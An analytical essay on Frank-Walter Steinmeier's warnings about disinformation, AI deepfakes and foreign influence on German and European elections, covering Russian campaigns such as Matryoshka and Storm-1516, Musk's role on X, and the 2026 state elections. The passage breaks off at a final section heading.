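# Frank-Walter Steinmeier on disinformation, deepfakes and the integrity of elections

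## The federal president's role and the terms of the debate

Frank-Walter Steinmeier, a Social Democrat, has been Germany's federal president, the head of state, since 2017. He was foreign minister from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2017. As president he has warned that online disinformation, AI-generated fakes and influence campaigns by foreign states endanger free elections. His second term ends on 18 March 2027, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Bundespräsidentenwahl 2027* (2026). The Federal Convention, which elects the president, will choose his successor in January 2027, ntv reported in *SPD macht Druck auf die Union bei der Bundespräsidenten-Frage* (2026).

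### The powers of the office

The federal president is not part of the federal government and, unlike the French president, does not govern. *Der Bundespräsident* (2016), a paper by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, traces this design to the Weimar Republic, whose president could dissolve parliament at any time and rule by decree in an emergency. Paul von Hindenburg used the emergency power to issue the Reichstag fire decree of 1933. The drafters of the Basic Law, the post-war constitution, wanted a much weaker president, and they also took the choice away from the voters. The president is elected by the Federal Convention, which consists of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and an equal number of electors sent by the state parliaments.

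The president has one real decision to make on elections, whether to dissolve the Bundestag early, and it comes up rarely. The Bundestag cannot dissolve itself. Under Article 68 of the Basic Law, a chancellor who loses a vote of confidence can propose a dissolution. The president then has 21 days to grant it and is free to refuse, according to the bpb, the Federal Agency for Civic Education. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste's *Auflösung des Bundestages und vorzeitige Wahlen* (2005) also describes the only other route, which opens when no candidate for chancellor wins an absolute majority in the Bundestag. The president sets the date of every Bundestag election as well. On 27 December 2024, Steinmeier dissolved the Bundestag and called an early election for 23 February 2025, as recorded in the Bundespräsidialamt's *Entscheidung über die Auflösung des Deutschen Bundestages gemäß Art. 68 des Grundgesetzes*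 (2024).

The federal president signs laws but cannot make them. Most constitutional lawyers think he may refuse to sign a law he considers unconstitutional, though presidents have seldom done so. He cannot refuse merely because he dislikes a law or thinks it too weak. His formal orders generally need the countersignature of the chancellor or a minister. He also has no authority over online platforms, so he cannot fine X or order TikTok to take down a video. EU law sets the duties of the largest platforms, and the European Commission supervises them.

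The federal president exerts influence mainly through speech. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the president performs the office's "integrative" function, which includes building a national consensus on basic values, partly through public addresses, receptions and visits. The first two presidents, Theodor Heuss and Heinrich Lübke, had hardly any political influence, and the image of the president as a "state notary" still influences how lawyers read the constitution. Steinmeier's warnings about elections reflect a more outspoken view of the office. He cannot penalise a platform or party that ignores his requests, so he relies on his audience's respect for the office.

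### Neutrality between parties

Much of that respect depends on the president's distance from party politics. Warning about manipulated elections makes that distance harder to keep, because someone is responsible for the manipulation and others may gain from it. A lawsuit that began in an election campaign concerned how far a president may go in naming them.

In August 2013, a few weeks before a Bundestag election, Steinmeier's predecessor Joachim Gauck spoke to several hundred vocational students in Berlin. While answering a question, he mentioned protests by supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) against a home for asylum seekers. He said the country needed citizens who would take to the streets and show the "nutcases" their limits. The NPD sued, arguing that he had broken his duty of neutrality and interfered in the campaign. The Federal Constitutional Court (2014)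 dismissed the case.

The judges agreed that constitutional tradition expects a president to keep some distance from parties, but they declined to make this a rule that courts enforce. Parties have a right to equal opportunities in elections, and a state body can violate it by taking sides. But the judges distinguished the president from the government. Ministers belong to parties that are competing for votes, and they control public money and large press offices. A president does not compete with the parties and has no comparable apparatus, although anything he says carries the weight of the office. A court should therefore step in only if he takes sides in a way that evidently neglects his integrative task, and so acts arbitrarily.

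A president may warn of dangers and name the groups or people he holds responsible, including a political party. He may exaggerate, and he need not set out his full reasoning. Remarks that add nothing to a factual debate and merely ostracise people, as insults generally do, are not protected. The judges allowed "nutcases" because they read it, in context, as a collective term for people who had learned nothing from National Socialism.

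Steinmeier's warnings therefore carry little legal risk, but the political argument over them has continued to the end of his term. In July 2026 the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit, a critic of his, reported on his last summer interview as president with the broadcaster ZDF. According to its article *Steinmeier verabschiedet sich endgültig von „Überparteilichkeit“* (2026), he said that nonpartisanship was "no longer" enough to defend the "system of democracy". The headline, which says he is bidding a final farewell to nonpartisanship, is the newspaper's interpretation. The remark as reported can also be read more mildly, as close to the Federal Constitutional Court's view that keeping a distance from parties does not require a president to be politically indifferent.

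### Disinformation, influence campaigns and deepfakes

In its guidance for the 2025 Bundestag election, last revised on 23 December 2024, the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community defined disinformation as false or misleading information that someone distributes on purpose. This is narrower than the way speakers in this debate often use the word, which is for anything false that circulates online. Under the ministry's definition, intent separates disinformation from honest error. The ministry also observes that many people pass on false reports out of worry, without meaning any harm. The same post can therefore be disinformation when its inventor publishes it and an honest mistake when a frightened neighbour forwards it. The ministry expressly includes disinformation from actors inside Germany who have no link to any state.

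A foreign influence campaign is an organised operation that a government directs. Several agents working together plant the same false story through different channels and use technical tricks to make it look popular and credible. They copy the websites of real newspapers, set up fake accounts, and use bots to post automatically and to mislead the algorithms that recommend content. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community, a false report commonly appears on a website first, fake accounts then spread it, and the operators delete the original page once the story is spreading. Copies can keep circulating for years.

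Two months before the 2025 vote, the ministry expected such attempts mainly from Russia, with migration, the war in Ukraine and climate policy as likely themes. It argued that attackers often aim to destroy trust in the election itself, rather than mainly to steer votes towards a particular party. It ruled out a cyberattack changing the final result, because Germans vote on paper and volunteers count the ballots in public. A campaign can therefore affect the election only by influencing what people believe, whether about a candidate or about the honesty of the count.

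Deepfakes, one of the tools of disinformation, are defined by the ministry as audio, image or video recordings faked with AI, for example so that a politician appears to say something they never said. Madeira and Albrecht (2025), in *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes*, a study for the Bundestag, distinguish them from "cheapfakes", which are harmful manipulations that need no advanced technology. One of their examples of a deepfake is a 2022 video in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to announce his country's surrender in a speech he had never given. If a forger had instead taken a genuine Zelensky speech, cut a sentence in half and added the caption "Zelensky surrenders", the result would have been a cheapfake, because the pictures and voice would be real and only the cut and the caption would deceive. Anyone can make one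 on a phone, and software that looks for traces of AI would find nothing.

The meaning of "deepfake" is not entirely settled. The EU's AI Act uses a wider definition, which also covers convincing AI images of places, objects and events with no person in them. Satire is also hard to classify. In 2023 the Zentrum für Politische Schönheit, an activist art group, released a deepfake in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz appeared to call for a ban on the party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). The federal government went to court, and in February 2024 a Berlin court prohibited the video's distribution. Madeira and Albrecht report that one reason was that viewers could not recognise it clearly enough as satire. The artists said they would appeal.

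The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, and requires those who use such systems to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. These labelling duties do not cover the doctored Zelensky caption, because it involved no AI. The Digital Services Act can apply to it, because that law concerns how content spreads, regardless of how it was made.

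### The ntv speech of November 2022

Steinmeier spoke about truth and public debate well before he made AI a theme. On 23 November 2022, he addressed journalists at the thirtieth anniversary of the news channel ntv (Steinmeier 2022, *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier beim Festakt „30 Jahren Nachrichtensender ntv“*). He did not mention AI, but argued that democracy needs informed citizens and that citizens cannot be informed without journalism.

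Steinmeier's main example was from eight days earlier, when missiles struck a Polish village near the Ukrainian border and killed two people. Within hours, before anyone knew who had fired them, some commentators were talking about an armed attack on a NATO member and the alliance's duty of mutual defence. Steinmeier called the speed of these judgements irresponsible and advised journalists to observe first, then explain, then judge. He anticipated the reply that newsrooms can always correct a mistake the next day. By then, he said, the false assessment has been circulating for hours or days and has frightened people or perhaps stirred them up.

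Steinmeier mostly criticised the press that evening for damaging public debate in good faith, which is not disinformation in the ministry's sense because there is no intent to deceive. He described journalists who guess wrong under pressure, amplify fights from Twitter, sharpen and scandalise stories to stand out, or try to educate their audience and enlist it for a political cause. He put part of the blame on working conditions, since publishers shrink their newsrooms and then ask the remaining staff for more videos, TikTok clips and podcasts, which makes reporting less thorough. He also argued that restraint makes commercial sense. If established media stop reporting carefully, he warned, their audience will leave for platforms built for speed and uproar, because Twitter will always be better at uproar than ntv or public television.

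Steinmeier mentioned deliberate falsehood only briefly, near the end. He said democracy is sensitive infrastructure that citizens must defend against attacks from inside and outside the country and against "politically motivated lies". He did not say whose lies he meant or ask anything of the platforms. The duty he described fell on journalists, but he also defended them, saying that reporters in Germany face insults, threats and physical attacks and that it is the state's job to protect them.

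### The Pour le mérite speech of June 2023

By the following summer, ChatGPT had been available for half a year and image generators were in wide use. In *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier*, delivered on 11 June 2023, Steinmeier (2023) addressed the members of Pour le mérite, a German order for distinguished scholars and artists. He discussed what AI might mean for learning, authorship and art, then turned to the question that troubled him most as president, which was how a society can debate and decide if it can no longer rely on facts.

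He also addressed a more distant worry, that governments might hand political decisions to machines that seem better informed and faster. He objected on principle that nobody elected the AI or the companies that run it. An algorithm may propose good decisions, even just ones, but it cannot be held accountable for them or give them legitimacy. Democracy, as he described it, consists of negotiation, dissent and civilised argument, which data about past decisions cannot replace. For that reason he did not expect AI to end democracy.

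Steinmeier considered manipulation the more concrete danger and gave two examples. A few weeks earlier, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon had circulated, presented as a serious news report. The fire department and a Pentagon spokesman denied it, but share prices had already dropped. In Germany, many channels had carried a supposed photograph of furious, dark-haired men above a xenophobic slogan. The men did not exist, and the image showed some of them with too many limbs. Steinmeier did not name the author or any party.

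Both cases involve forgery rather than hasty reporting, but they support the point he had made to the journalists at ntv that corrections arrive late and do not reach everyone who saw the original. They show less about voting, since the effect he cited in the Pentagon case was a fall in the stock market, for which he gave no figure, and he did not discuss elections in the speech.

He also addressed the objection that people have doctored photographs for about as long as photography has existed. He replied that almost anyone can now make a fake in seconds and spread it without limit, and that the fakes keep getting better. He mentioned that typing "fake photo" into Google brought up "create" as a suggestion before "recognise". That example is anecdotal, but two years later Madeira and Albrecht also found that producing and publishing a deepfake takes comparatively little effort.

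Steinmeier said that neither technology alone nor any single measure would be enough. He argued that people need a kind of general digital education, so that they check an AI's answers instead of trusting them because they sound plausible. He also wanted a legal and ethical framework with effective standards and supervisory bodies, and independent journalism that can expose malicious uses of AI without depending on AI for its own research. He suggested that it might be time for a kind of visible watermark that shows when AI has produced a picture or text.

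The EU had not yet passed the AI Act when he said this. The law that followed a year later resembles his suggestion, except that the mark AI companies must add has to be machine-readable and need not be visible to people. Madeira and Albrecht point out that malicious actors can tamper with or get around either kind of watermark.

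## How AI fakes harm elections, in Steinmeier's account

Steinmeier described AI fakes to the members of Pour le mérite in June 2023. In the weeks before Germans voted for the European Parliament on 9 June 2024, he made two prominent appeals for democracy but did not mention AI in either. He explained the problem in full a month after the vote.

### Before the European election

Steinmeier made the earlier appeal jointly with the presidents of Italy and Austria, Mattarella and Van der Bellen. In their *Joint Declaration on European elections* of 11 May 2024, they called on citizens to vote and described voting as a simple but powerful way to strengthen democracy. They wanted to defend an order in which governments answer to "an informed citizenry", the media are independent and politics seeks solutions through lively but civilised debate. They did not discuss what might leave citizens badly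 informed, and they mentioned neither disinformation nor AI. They worried about authoritarian systems elsewhere in the world and about people in Europe who question both democratic principles and the European project.

The interior ministry (BMI) was more explicit. Its *Protecting the European elections from hybrid threats, including disinformation* warned of foreign states that try to sway voters and discredit elections, and the ministry repeated the warning before the 2025 vote.

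On 23 May 2024, at the state ceremony for the 75th anniversary of the Basic Law, Steinmeier mentioned fake news in a single clause. He asked how the constitution's promises fit with a country in which fake news floods social media and the spaces for debate grow ever narrower. The clause came in a list of complaints, between attacks on journalists and the online abuse of women. He did not say who produces the fake news or connect it with the coming vote. When he called self-assertion "the task of our time", he was speaking mainly about Russia's war, defence spending and violence against politicians.

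In the same speech he gave reasons for public distrust that have nothing to do with fakes. He said many people ask why some children leave primary school unable to read and write, why bridges are in disrepair and why permits take so long. He said these questions often come from the middle of society, and politicians should answer them convincingly so that the alienation between politics and society does not grow.

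After the vote, Steinmeier told the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk that anti-European populists had made remarkable gains in France, Austria and Germany. In the remarks Nordot carried, he worried about what their success could do to the European Union and did not mention fakes.

### The diagnosis of July 2024

On 10 July 2024, Steinmeier spoke at Forum Bellevue, a series of discussions at his official residence in Berlin. His guests were Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal. He began with a question the writer Frank Schirrmacher had raised a decade earlier, whether an age of "technological totalitarianism" had begun in which digital machines deprive people of their independence. Elections were one part of this larger subject. In his view, citizens who supply data to technologies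 they do not understand, and then come to depend on them, are moving away from the Enlightenment idea of thinking for oneself.

Steinmeier said in the speech that disinformation is old, but that AI makes it massively stronger. The more people question the work of journalists and the findings of scientists, he argued, the harder it becomes to hold a constructive debate based on reason. It is therefore much easier to sow instability in the digital age. He said autocracies infiltrate public debate in democracies and try to corrode them with the "poison of mistrust". They try to disrupt elections and the way citizens form opinions in order to discredit democracy itself.

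In Steinmeier's account, a fake can do harm without changing any votes. A forged video of officials shredding ballots might persuade nobody to switch parties but still convince the losing side that the count was rigged. The forger would then have done the harm Steinmeier fears, even though the result was the same. His claim is hard to test because an unchanged result doesn't refute it, and a fall in trust could also come from the state of the schools and bridges he mentioned in May.

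To support his concern, he cited a risk report the World Economic Forum had published that January. In his summary, its analysts ranked AI-generated fake news, cyberattacks and disinformation above extreme weather, social polarisation and even armed conflict. He added that this was by no means a prediction, because governments, companies and societies decide how great the danger to democracy becomes. His caution is sensible, because such a ranking measures how worried its compilers are, not how many voters a fake has deceived.

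The link between AI and doubts about journalism and science is the least developed part of the speech. Steinmeier did not explain how a fake video would lead someone to distrust a climate researcher. Two years later, on 28 June 2026, he told Nobel laureates in Lindau that people who doubt findings on climate change or vaccination are especially often people who already regard democracy and its institutions with scepticism, rejection or even hatred. This may mean that hostility to institutions comes before the doubts, in which case fakes may mostly reach people who want to believe them.

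At Forum Bellevue he mentioned computers that imitate voices and photographs, but did not use the word "deepfake". He did in Lindau, where he said that deepfakes blur the line between fact and fake. His main concern there was for the people depicted. He said that a single post can destroy a person's honour, often irrevocably, because exposing the fake later does not undo the damage, and that women and girls suffer most. He then said that AI-generated content is also being used to undermine trust in democracy and its institutions, without mentioning elections. This order reflects how people use the technology. According to an estimate cited by the bpb, 98 per cent of deepfakes on social media are pornographic, and 99 per cent of the victims are women. Politicians are targets too. In the foreword to a report on deepfakes, a Bundestag committee noted that some members of parliament had seen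 their own face or voice used without consent.

### Measuring the effect on votes

Russian campaigns targeted the 2024 European election. According to Meyer (2026), in *Wahlen im Visier*, a study written with Julia Smirnova for the German research institute CeMAS, large Russian disinformation campaigns were known until 2026 mainly from European and Bundestag elections. It is much harder to establish whether the campaigns changed anyone's vote. Science Media Center Germany's *Desinformation vor der Europawahl 2024* (2024), available to journalists before polling day, explains that the large platforms release little data, informative studies are difficult to design, and many influences act on a voter at once. People often suspect in hindsight that disinformation decided the 2016 US election, but this is hard to prove.

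Politik & Kultur described a case from Slovakia, where audio files appeared on Facebook shortly before the parliamentary election in autumn 2023. In them, the liberal candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Someone had used AI to imitate both voices. The recording spread very quickly, and Slovakia's 48-hour ban on campaigning before an election left hardly any chance to correct it. Šimečka's pro-Russian rival won. The timing fits Steinmeier's point that corrections come too late, but it does not establish that Šimečka lost because of the recording. For that, one would need to know how many people heard it, believed it and would otherwise have voted for him.

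Those who consider the fears of 2024 exaggerated can appeal to research on political posts in general. Humprecht, Kleinen-von Königslöw and Ohme (2026), in *Einfluss sozialer Medien auf die Landtagswahlen im September 2026*, a briefing for journalists, observed that most people's political attitudes are already firm. Some studies find that posts shift attitudes in the short term, but the effect often fades soon. The briefing also noted that small shifts can matter when a majority depends on them. This was less of a concern in the European election than it might be elsewhere, because Germany fills its 96 seats in the European Parliament by proportional representation, so moving one per cent of the vote moves about one seat.

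One German figure suggests a direct effect on votes. Pawelec (2025), a researcher at the ethics centre IZEW, cited a September 2025 survey in which 15 per cent of respondents said they had at some point believed a deepfake. Of that group, 15 per cent, or a little over 2 per cent of all respondents, said it had led them to make a misguided voting decision.

That would be a substantial number in a close race, but it is a weak basis for estimating an effect. The respondents were explaining their own past votes, and people are often poor judges of why they voted as they did. Someone who still believes a deepfake cannot report having fallen for it, so the true share might be higher. The question also covered any deepfake a person had ever believed, so the votes could be spread over several elections. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out. If 12 of the 22 had wrongly turned against one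 party and 10 had wrongly turned towards it, that party would have lost two votes on balance. Pawelec thought that deepfakes have the potential to distort elections but that researchers can hardly trace the effect of a single one.

### The German state elections of 2026

Saxony-Anhalt elected its state parliament on 6 September 2026, and Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern followed on 20 September. Lower Saxony held local elections the same autumn. According to Meyer, Russian campaigns targeted state and local elections in Germany on a large scale for the first time. The four campaigns or actors involved aimed to influence opinion before the vote and to undermine trust in the integrity of the elections. Steinmeier had attributed a very similar purpose to autocracies two years earlier.

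Researchers know the most about a campaign they call Matryoshka or Operation Overload, which has been running since 2023. In *Matrjoschka*, an article for the fact-checking site Mimikama, Wannenmacher (2026) explained how the campaign's makers produce its videos. They copy the logo of a well-known news organisation such as Tagesschau or Spiegel and add a real photograph of a politician. They then add an accusation of corruption, violence or addiction, accompanied by dramatic music or an AI-generated voice that imitates a newsreader. Some videos also include an invented quotation from a journalist or official that seems to confirm the accusation.

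AI makes this work cheaper, but the credibility comes mostly from the stolen logo. A video that combines a logo, a real photograph and music needs no AI and would count as a cheapfake. The method has hardly changed since 2023, but the choice of victims is new. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer 2026), another CeMAS analysis with Smirnova, documents 141 different videos between 30 June and 28 August, with false claims about 53 politicians from the CDU, SPD, Greens, Left Party and FDP. Many of the targets were candidates for state or local office. Germany's domestic intelligence service spoke of a "new quality". Of 338 posts in a separate collection that the broadcaster MDR had evaluated by mid-August, more than a quarter concerned the CDU, 65 the Greens and 41 the SPD. MDR knew of none about the AfD or the BSW, two parties with more pro-Russian positions. Wannenmacher adds that nothing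 in the evaluated reports links either party to the campaign.

The campaign behind these videos reached hardly anyone, Bernhard (2026) found in *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen*, an investigation for the newsroom CORRECTIV, although view counts on X suggested an audience of tens of thousands. Many clips supposedly made by German media were in English, and some of the accompanying posts were in Spanish or Japanese, so they were poorly suited to winning over voters in Magdeburg. The operators also email their fakes to fact-checkers and ask them to investigate. Experts and the interior ministry told Bernhard that the campaign relies on journalists and politicians to provide an audience by mentioning the fakes. Meyer suspects that the campaign also aims to swamp newsrooms with so many false claims that they have less time for other work. If so, the damage to reasoned debate that Steinmeier described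 would begin in the newsroom, whether or not voters see the videos.

The connection to the Russian state is probable but not proven. Meyer cited earlier research that ties the campaign to two Russian companies working for the presidential administration, based on shared tactics, overlapping distribution networks and a leaked presentation. The broadcaster DW reported in August 2026 that nobody had yet established a definitive link. It described a smaller clue, a post in Spanish that abbreviated the FDP's name as "SvDP", as a Russian speaker might.

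AI videos on YouTube may have been a greater problem. *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) describes one in which a newsreader announces that the established parties could manipulate postal votes in Saxony-Anhalt to cheat the AfD of victory. Both the newsreader and the story are invented. Thousands of German-language disinformation videos of this type had already circulated on YouTube in 2025 and collected hundreds of millions of views. Many of the 2026 videos attacked politicians of several parties and openly promoted the AfD. In many cases nobody knows who makes them or whether their motives are political, since a large audience also brings in advertising money. In his diagnosis of July 2024, Steinmeier concentrates on autocracies and says little about people who may spread lies about an election only to make money.

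Many of the AfD's own campaign images in Saxony-Anhalt were also AI-generated, according to Die Zeit's *AfD-Wahlkampagne* (2026). A party that openly uses such images does not necessarily deceive anyone, so they should not be counted as fakes.

The AfD won decisively in Saxony-Anhalt. It is hard to credit Matryoshka with the victory, because its videos had such a small audience and some polls had put the party up to 20 percentage points ahead of the CDU. Whether the YouTube videos contributed is unclear, because view counts do not show how many viewers could vote in the state or believed what they saw.

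Accusations of fraud circulated before and after the vote, but fact-checkers in the Eurovision News Spotlight network found no evidence for them. A video of election workers destroying AfD ballots was staged, and clips with the logos of DW, ARD and the BBC falsely accused the CDU of registering fake ballots under the names of Nazi-era soldiers. According to dpa-AFX's *Beobachter* (2026), observers from Plattform Wahlen noticed no significant incidents on polling day but did find targeted disinformation. The election was therefore sound while people were being told that it was not, which is what Steinmeier's argument would lead one to expect. It is unknown how many of them believed the accusations.

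The harm to individual candidates is easier to see. The videos accused a Left Party candidate for the state parliament in Saxony-Anhalt of several crimes, including murders, although the police confirmed that they were not investigating him. He said he did not want such things about him on the internet but knew he could do nothing about it. Steinmeier had described this kind of harm in Lindau that June. A small audience makes it only a little less serious in a local race, where many voters know the candidate.

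### Whether warnings do harm

If Matryoshka depends on journalists and politicians for its audience, those who warn about it may be helping it. Wannenmacher notes that anyone who forwards one of the clips increases its reach, even if they are refuting it. A warning may also do harm without spreading any particular fake. Voters who repeatedly hear that hostile powers are manipulating elections might conclude that the results cannot be trusted, as the forgers want. In September 2026 Benjamin Shultz of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, quoted in *Experten warnen vor Deepfakes im Wahlkampf* (2026), predicted a further loss of trust in politics. If he is right, it will be hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the fakes and how much from the alarm about them.

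The counterargument is that silence also does harm, because it leaves slandered candidates without a defence and gives voters who come across a fake no reason to suspect it. The effect of a warning also depends heavily on its wording. Wannenmacher described in detail how the Matryoshka videos were made but deliberately left out the victims' names and the specific accusations against them. The interior ministry's reminder in 2024 that Germans vote on paper and count the votes in public gave people a reason to trust the result as well as a reason for concern.

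Steinmeier's warning at Forum Bellevue was general. He described no individual fake, which avoided publicizing any, but he also gave his listeners little help in telling a sound election from a manipulated one. He reassured them only by insisting that the danger is not inevitable and by pointing to remedies such as a label showing where information comes from. A sentence about how votes are counted would have made the reassurance stronger.

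Turnout in Saxony-Anhalt is slight evidence against the fear that warnings put people off voting. After weeks of public alarm about Russian fakes, it was high enough to surprise the communication researcher Christian von Sikorski, who called it pleasing in Freie Universität Berlin's *Nach der Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026). But high turnout is compatible with considerable mistrust, because people also vote when they distrust those in power.

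## Foreign influence on the 2025 German federal election

Steinmeier was more specific on 27 December 2024, when he dissolved the Bundestag and called the early election. He said that outside influence is a danger to democracy, whether covert, as it evidently had been in Romania, or "open and blatant", as on the platform X. He rejected all such attempts and insisted that only Germany's eligible voters decide the election. He also asked for a campaign of "respect and decency", according to The Irish Times' *German president dissolves parliament for February elections* (2024).

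Brussels Signal (2024) quoted the remarks at length, and NDTV's *German President Dissolves Parliament For February 23 Snap Elections* (2024) also includes the key sentence, in which Steinmeier named the platform but not its owner, Elon Musk. Some reports added Musk's name. The conservative American blog Legal Insurrection, in *German President Announces Snap Election, Warns Against ‘Elon Musk’s Influence’* (2024), quoted the German newspaper Merkur, which wrote that Steinmeier had targeted Musk. The phrase quoted in the blog's headline is not in Steinmeier's sentence.

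Most listeners probably thought of Musk anyway, but Steinmeier's sentence could be a warning about either Musk or X. The first would concern one man's opinions, which he could publish anywhere, and the second a company's control over which posts millions of people see.

### The annulled election in Romania

Călin Georgescu, a pro-Kremlin outsider, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the round on 6 December. The country's secret service had found evidence of Russian manipulation, some of it on social media, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over possible breaches of the Digital Services Act. The news site Stol.it reported that someone had published a way into the election commission's websites on Russian online platforms.

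This evidence suggests that there was probably a hidden campaign for Georgescu and that Russia was probably behind it, but it does not show how many votes the campaign won him. Wittke (2026), in *Gefährdete Wahlen, geforderte Union*, a University of Vienna study of how European institutions discussed the case, still calls foreign influence "possible". Romania's domestic problems also played a part. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The Growing Success of Right-Wing Populists Is Exposing Democratic Deficits in Romania* treats the annulment as a symptom of a deep crisis, in which manipulative social media campaigns are linked to current social tensions and to wounds left by the Securitate, the communist-era secret police. On that view, the campaign exploited existing distrust.

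Romania repeated the election in May 2025. In *Which urgent tech lessons must the EU take from Romania's election?*, Radu, an Oxford scholar of technology policy, described a coordinated disinformation campaign on TikTok and a message alleging electoral interference that Telegram sent out on the eve of the decisive second round. The rerun therefore faced pressure similar to what had led the court to annul the first vote, and this time some of it came openly from a platform.

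### Storm-1516 and the fake Habeck video

Russian operations also targeted the German campaign covertly. One, known as Doppelgänger, publishes false articles on cloned news sites with web addresses that resemble the real ones. Euronews (2025) reported four days before the vote that a German non-profit had found it active again. Another, which Microsoft tracks as Storm-1516, invents news outlets and often witnesses.

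*German Elections Misinformation Tracking Center* (Schmid, 2025), an overview for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, traces the history of one such fake. On 19 November 2024 someone anonymously registered the website "Echo der Zeit", which posed as a German news outlet. On 5 December the site published an article about Robert Habeck, the Greens' candidate for chancellor. In an accompanying video, a woman supposedly named Milina Graz claimed that Habeck had assaulted her in 2017, when he was environment minister of the state of Schleswig-Holstein.

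The makers of the video used AI, apparently face-swapping software, to put an invented woman's face over real footage of the Russian athlete Julia Lipnitskaja, and they seem to have added an invented voice. The detection tool TrueMedia and the fact-checkers at Mimikama identified the video as AI-generated. The movements were unnatural, the facial features were out of proportion, and the supposedly German woman had a Russian accent. Detection software can be wrong, so the age of the newspaper's website, which any reader can look up, is perhaps the better clue. The site was sixteen days old when it claimed to have the biggest scandal of the campaign.

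Other false stories distorted real events. In September 2024 Germany and Kenya signed a labour agreement for skilled workers that set no quota. A false report, which researchers have linked to Storm-1516, described it as a plan to bring 1.9 million Kenyans to Germany and received millions of views on X, Facebook and Telegram. NewsGuard identified 22 false claims about the election, not all of them from Russia. It also attributed 102 fake German local news sites to John Mark Dougan, whom it describes as a Russian disinformation operative.

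The Habeck video was already three weeks old when Steinmeier dissolved parliament, but he took his example of covert influence from Romania.

### Musk and X in the campaign

On 20 December 2024, Musk declared his support for the AfD on X, where he has more than 200 million followers, and Alice Weidel, the party's leader, thanked him, according to DW's *German politicians criticize Musk backing for far-right AfD* (2024). He posted several times that only the AfD could save Germany, including after the deadly attack on the Magdeburg Christmas market that same day. Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, asked whether this was not the definition of foreign interference. Musk then published an opinion piece in a German Sunday newspaper (Fortune, 2024). In January he held a live conversation with Weidel on X, and he later appeared by video at an AfD campaign event.

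Musk also called Steinmeier an "anti-democratic tyrant" in reply to a post by Naomi Seibt, an influencer close to the AfD who had criticised the president. Steinmeier's office told reporters that it had noted the post and would not comment, according to DW.

Besides endorsing the AfD, Musk spread false statements of fact. DW found that he had shared a false claim that the AfD was winning every mock election in German schools by a huge margin, in a post that received close to 12 million views. On 9 January he wrote "Wow" above a chart according to which Afghans and Pakistanis in Germany were 16 times as likely as Germans to be involved in rape. DW checked the calculation with the Federal Criminal Police Office and a criminologist. The chart's author had counted suspects rather than convicted offenders, and had included suspects in sexual assault cases under the heading of rape. The author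 had also divided the number of suspects, who included tourists and people passing through, by the number of permanent residents of each nationality, which makes the rate too high. Musk's posts were disinformation in the interior ministry's sense only if he knew that they were false.

The German government seemed unsure how seriously to take Musk. On 30 December a spokeswoman said it was a fact that he was trying to influence the election, though the government played down his comments, according to DW's *Germany says Elon Musk seeking to sway February election* (2024). A week later another spokesman said people were wrong to act as if Musk could sway a country of 84 million with untruths, half-truths and opinions, DW reported. On 22 January the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, met the platforms and told them to do more against disinformation, according to the German Federal Ministry of the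 Interior's *Protecting the Bundestag elections* (2025). These positions are compatible, since Musk could try to influence the election and fail, but they make Steinmeier's warning look stronger than the government's own assessment of Musk.

### Munich and Gütersloh

Steinmeier opened the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, nine days before the vote. In his speech, *Partnerships and alliances are worthwhile* (Steinmeier, 2025), he told foreign guests that an early election was unusual for Germany but "no cause for concern". He then set out four theses, the last of which was "Democracy is not a playpen for disruption!"

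Steinmeier argued that disruption, which tech entrepreneurs and populists both praise, has transformed many markets, but that democracy is not a business model. He said Russia was waging a hybrid war on liberal democracy through digital communication, and China was using digital technology to extend autocratic power. In the United States, he saw an unprecedented concentration of technological, financial and political power. He said a small elite of businesspeople had the means and the desire to rewrite much of the "liberal democracy playbook", and some of them openly despised democratic institutions. He again did not name Musk, and he mentioned X only once, alongside TikTok, when he demanded that platforms obey EU law.

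Steinmeier had objected in December to influence from outside Germany, but in Munich his objection was that so few people held so much power. That would be just as worrying if the owner of X were a German citizen living in Germany.

US Vice President JD Vance told the conference later that day that he worried most about the threat to Europe from within, not from Russia or China. He said European governments were retreating from free speech and ignoring their own voters, and gave Romania as one example. He argued that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign online advertising could destroy a democracy, that democracy had not been very strong to begin with. He also said there was no room for "firewalls", the German term for the other parties' refusal to work with the AfD. During his visit he met Weidel but not Chancellor Scholz, according to Euronews.

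Steinmeier replied on 20 February, three days before the vote, in Gütersloh, where the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, awarded a prize to Maia Sandu, the president of Moldova. In *A role model to all those who do not want to leave*, Steinmeier (2025) said Vance's speech had raised doubts about whether the two sides of the Atlantic still agreed on the future of democracy, but that he did not want to go into details. He repeated his criticism of the small elite and added that it was now also supporting "forces in Germany that have contempt for the institutions of democracy". He said democracy's ability to assert itself was at stake. He did not name Musk or the AfD, but listeners almost certainly understood that he meant them.

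Steinmeier did not respond to Vance's argument about Romania and free speech, but his praise of Sandu contained the beginnings of an answer. He recalled that during his state visit in 2021, her staff called her into a neighbouring room to tell her that Russia would cut off Moldova's gas within 24 hours unless the country accepted a 25 per cent price rise. Such pressure goes well beyond some online advertising. But Vance could also have cited Sandu's re-election in November 2024 as evidence that voters can withstand a hostile campaign, since she won despite a stream of disinformation and no court had to annul the vote.

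### Whether open influence is the same wrong

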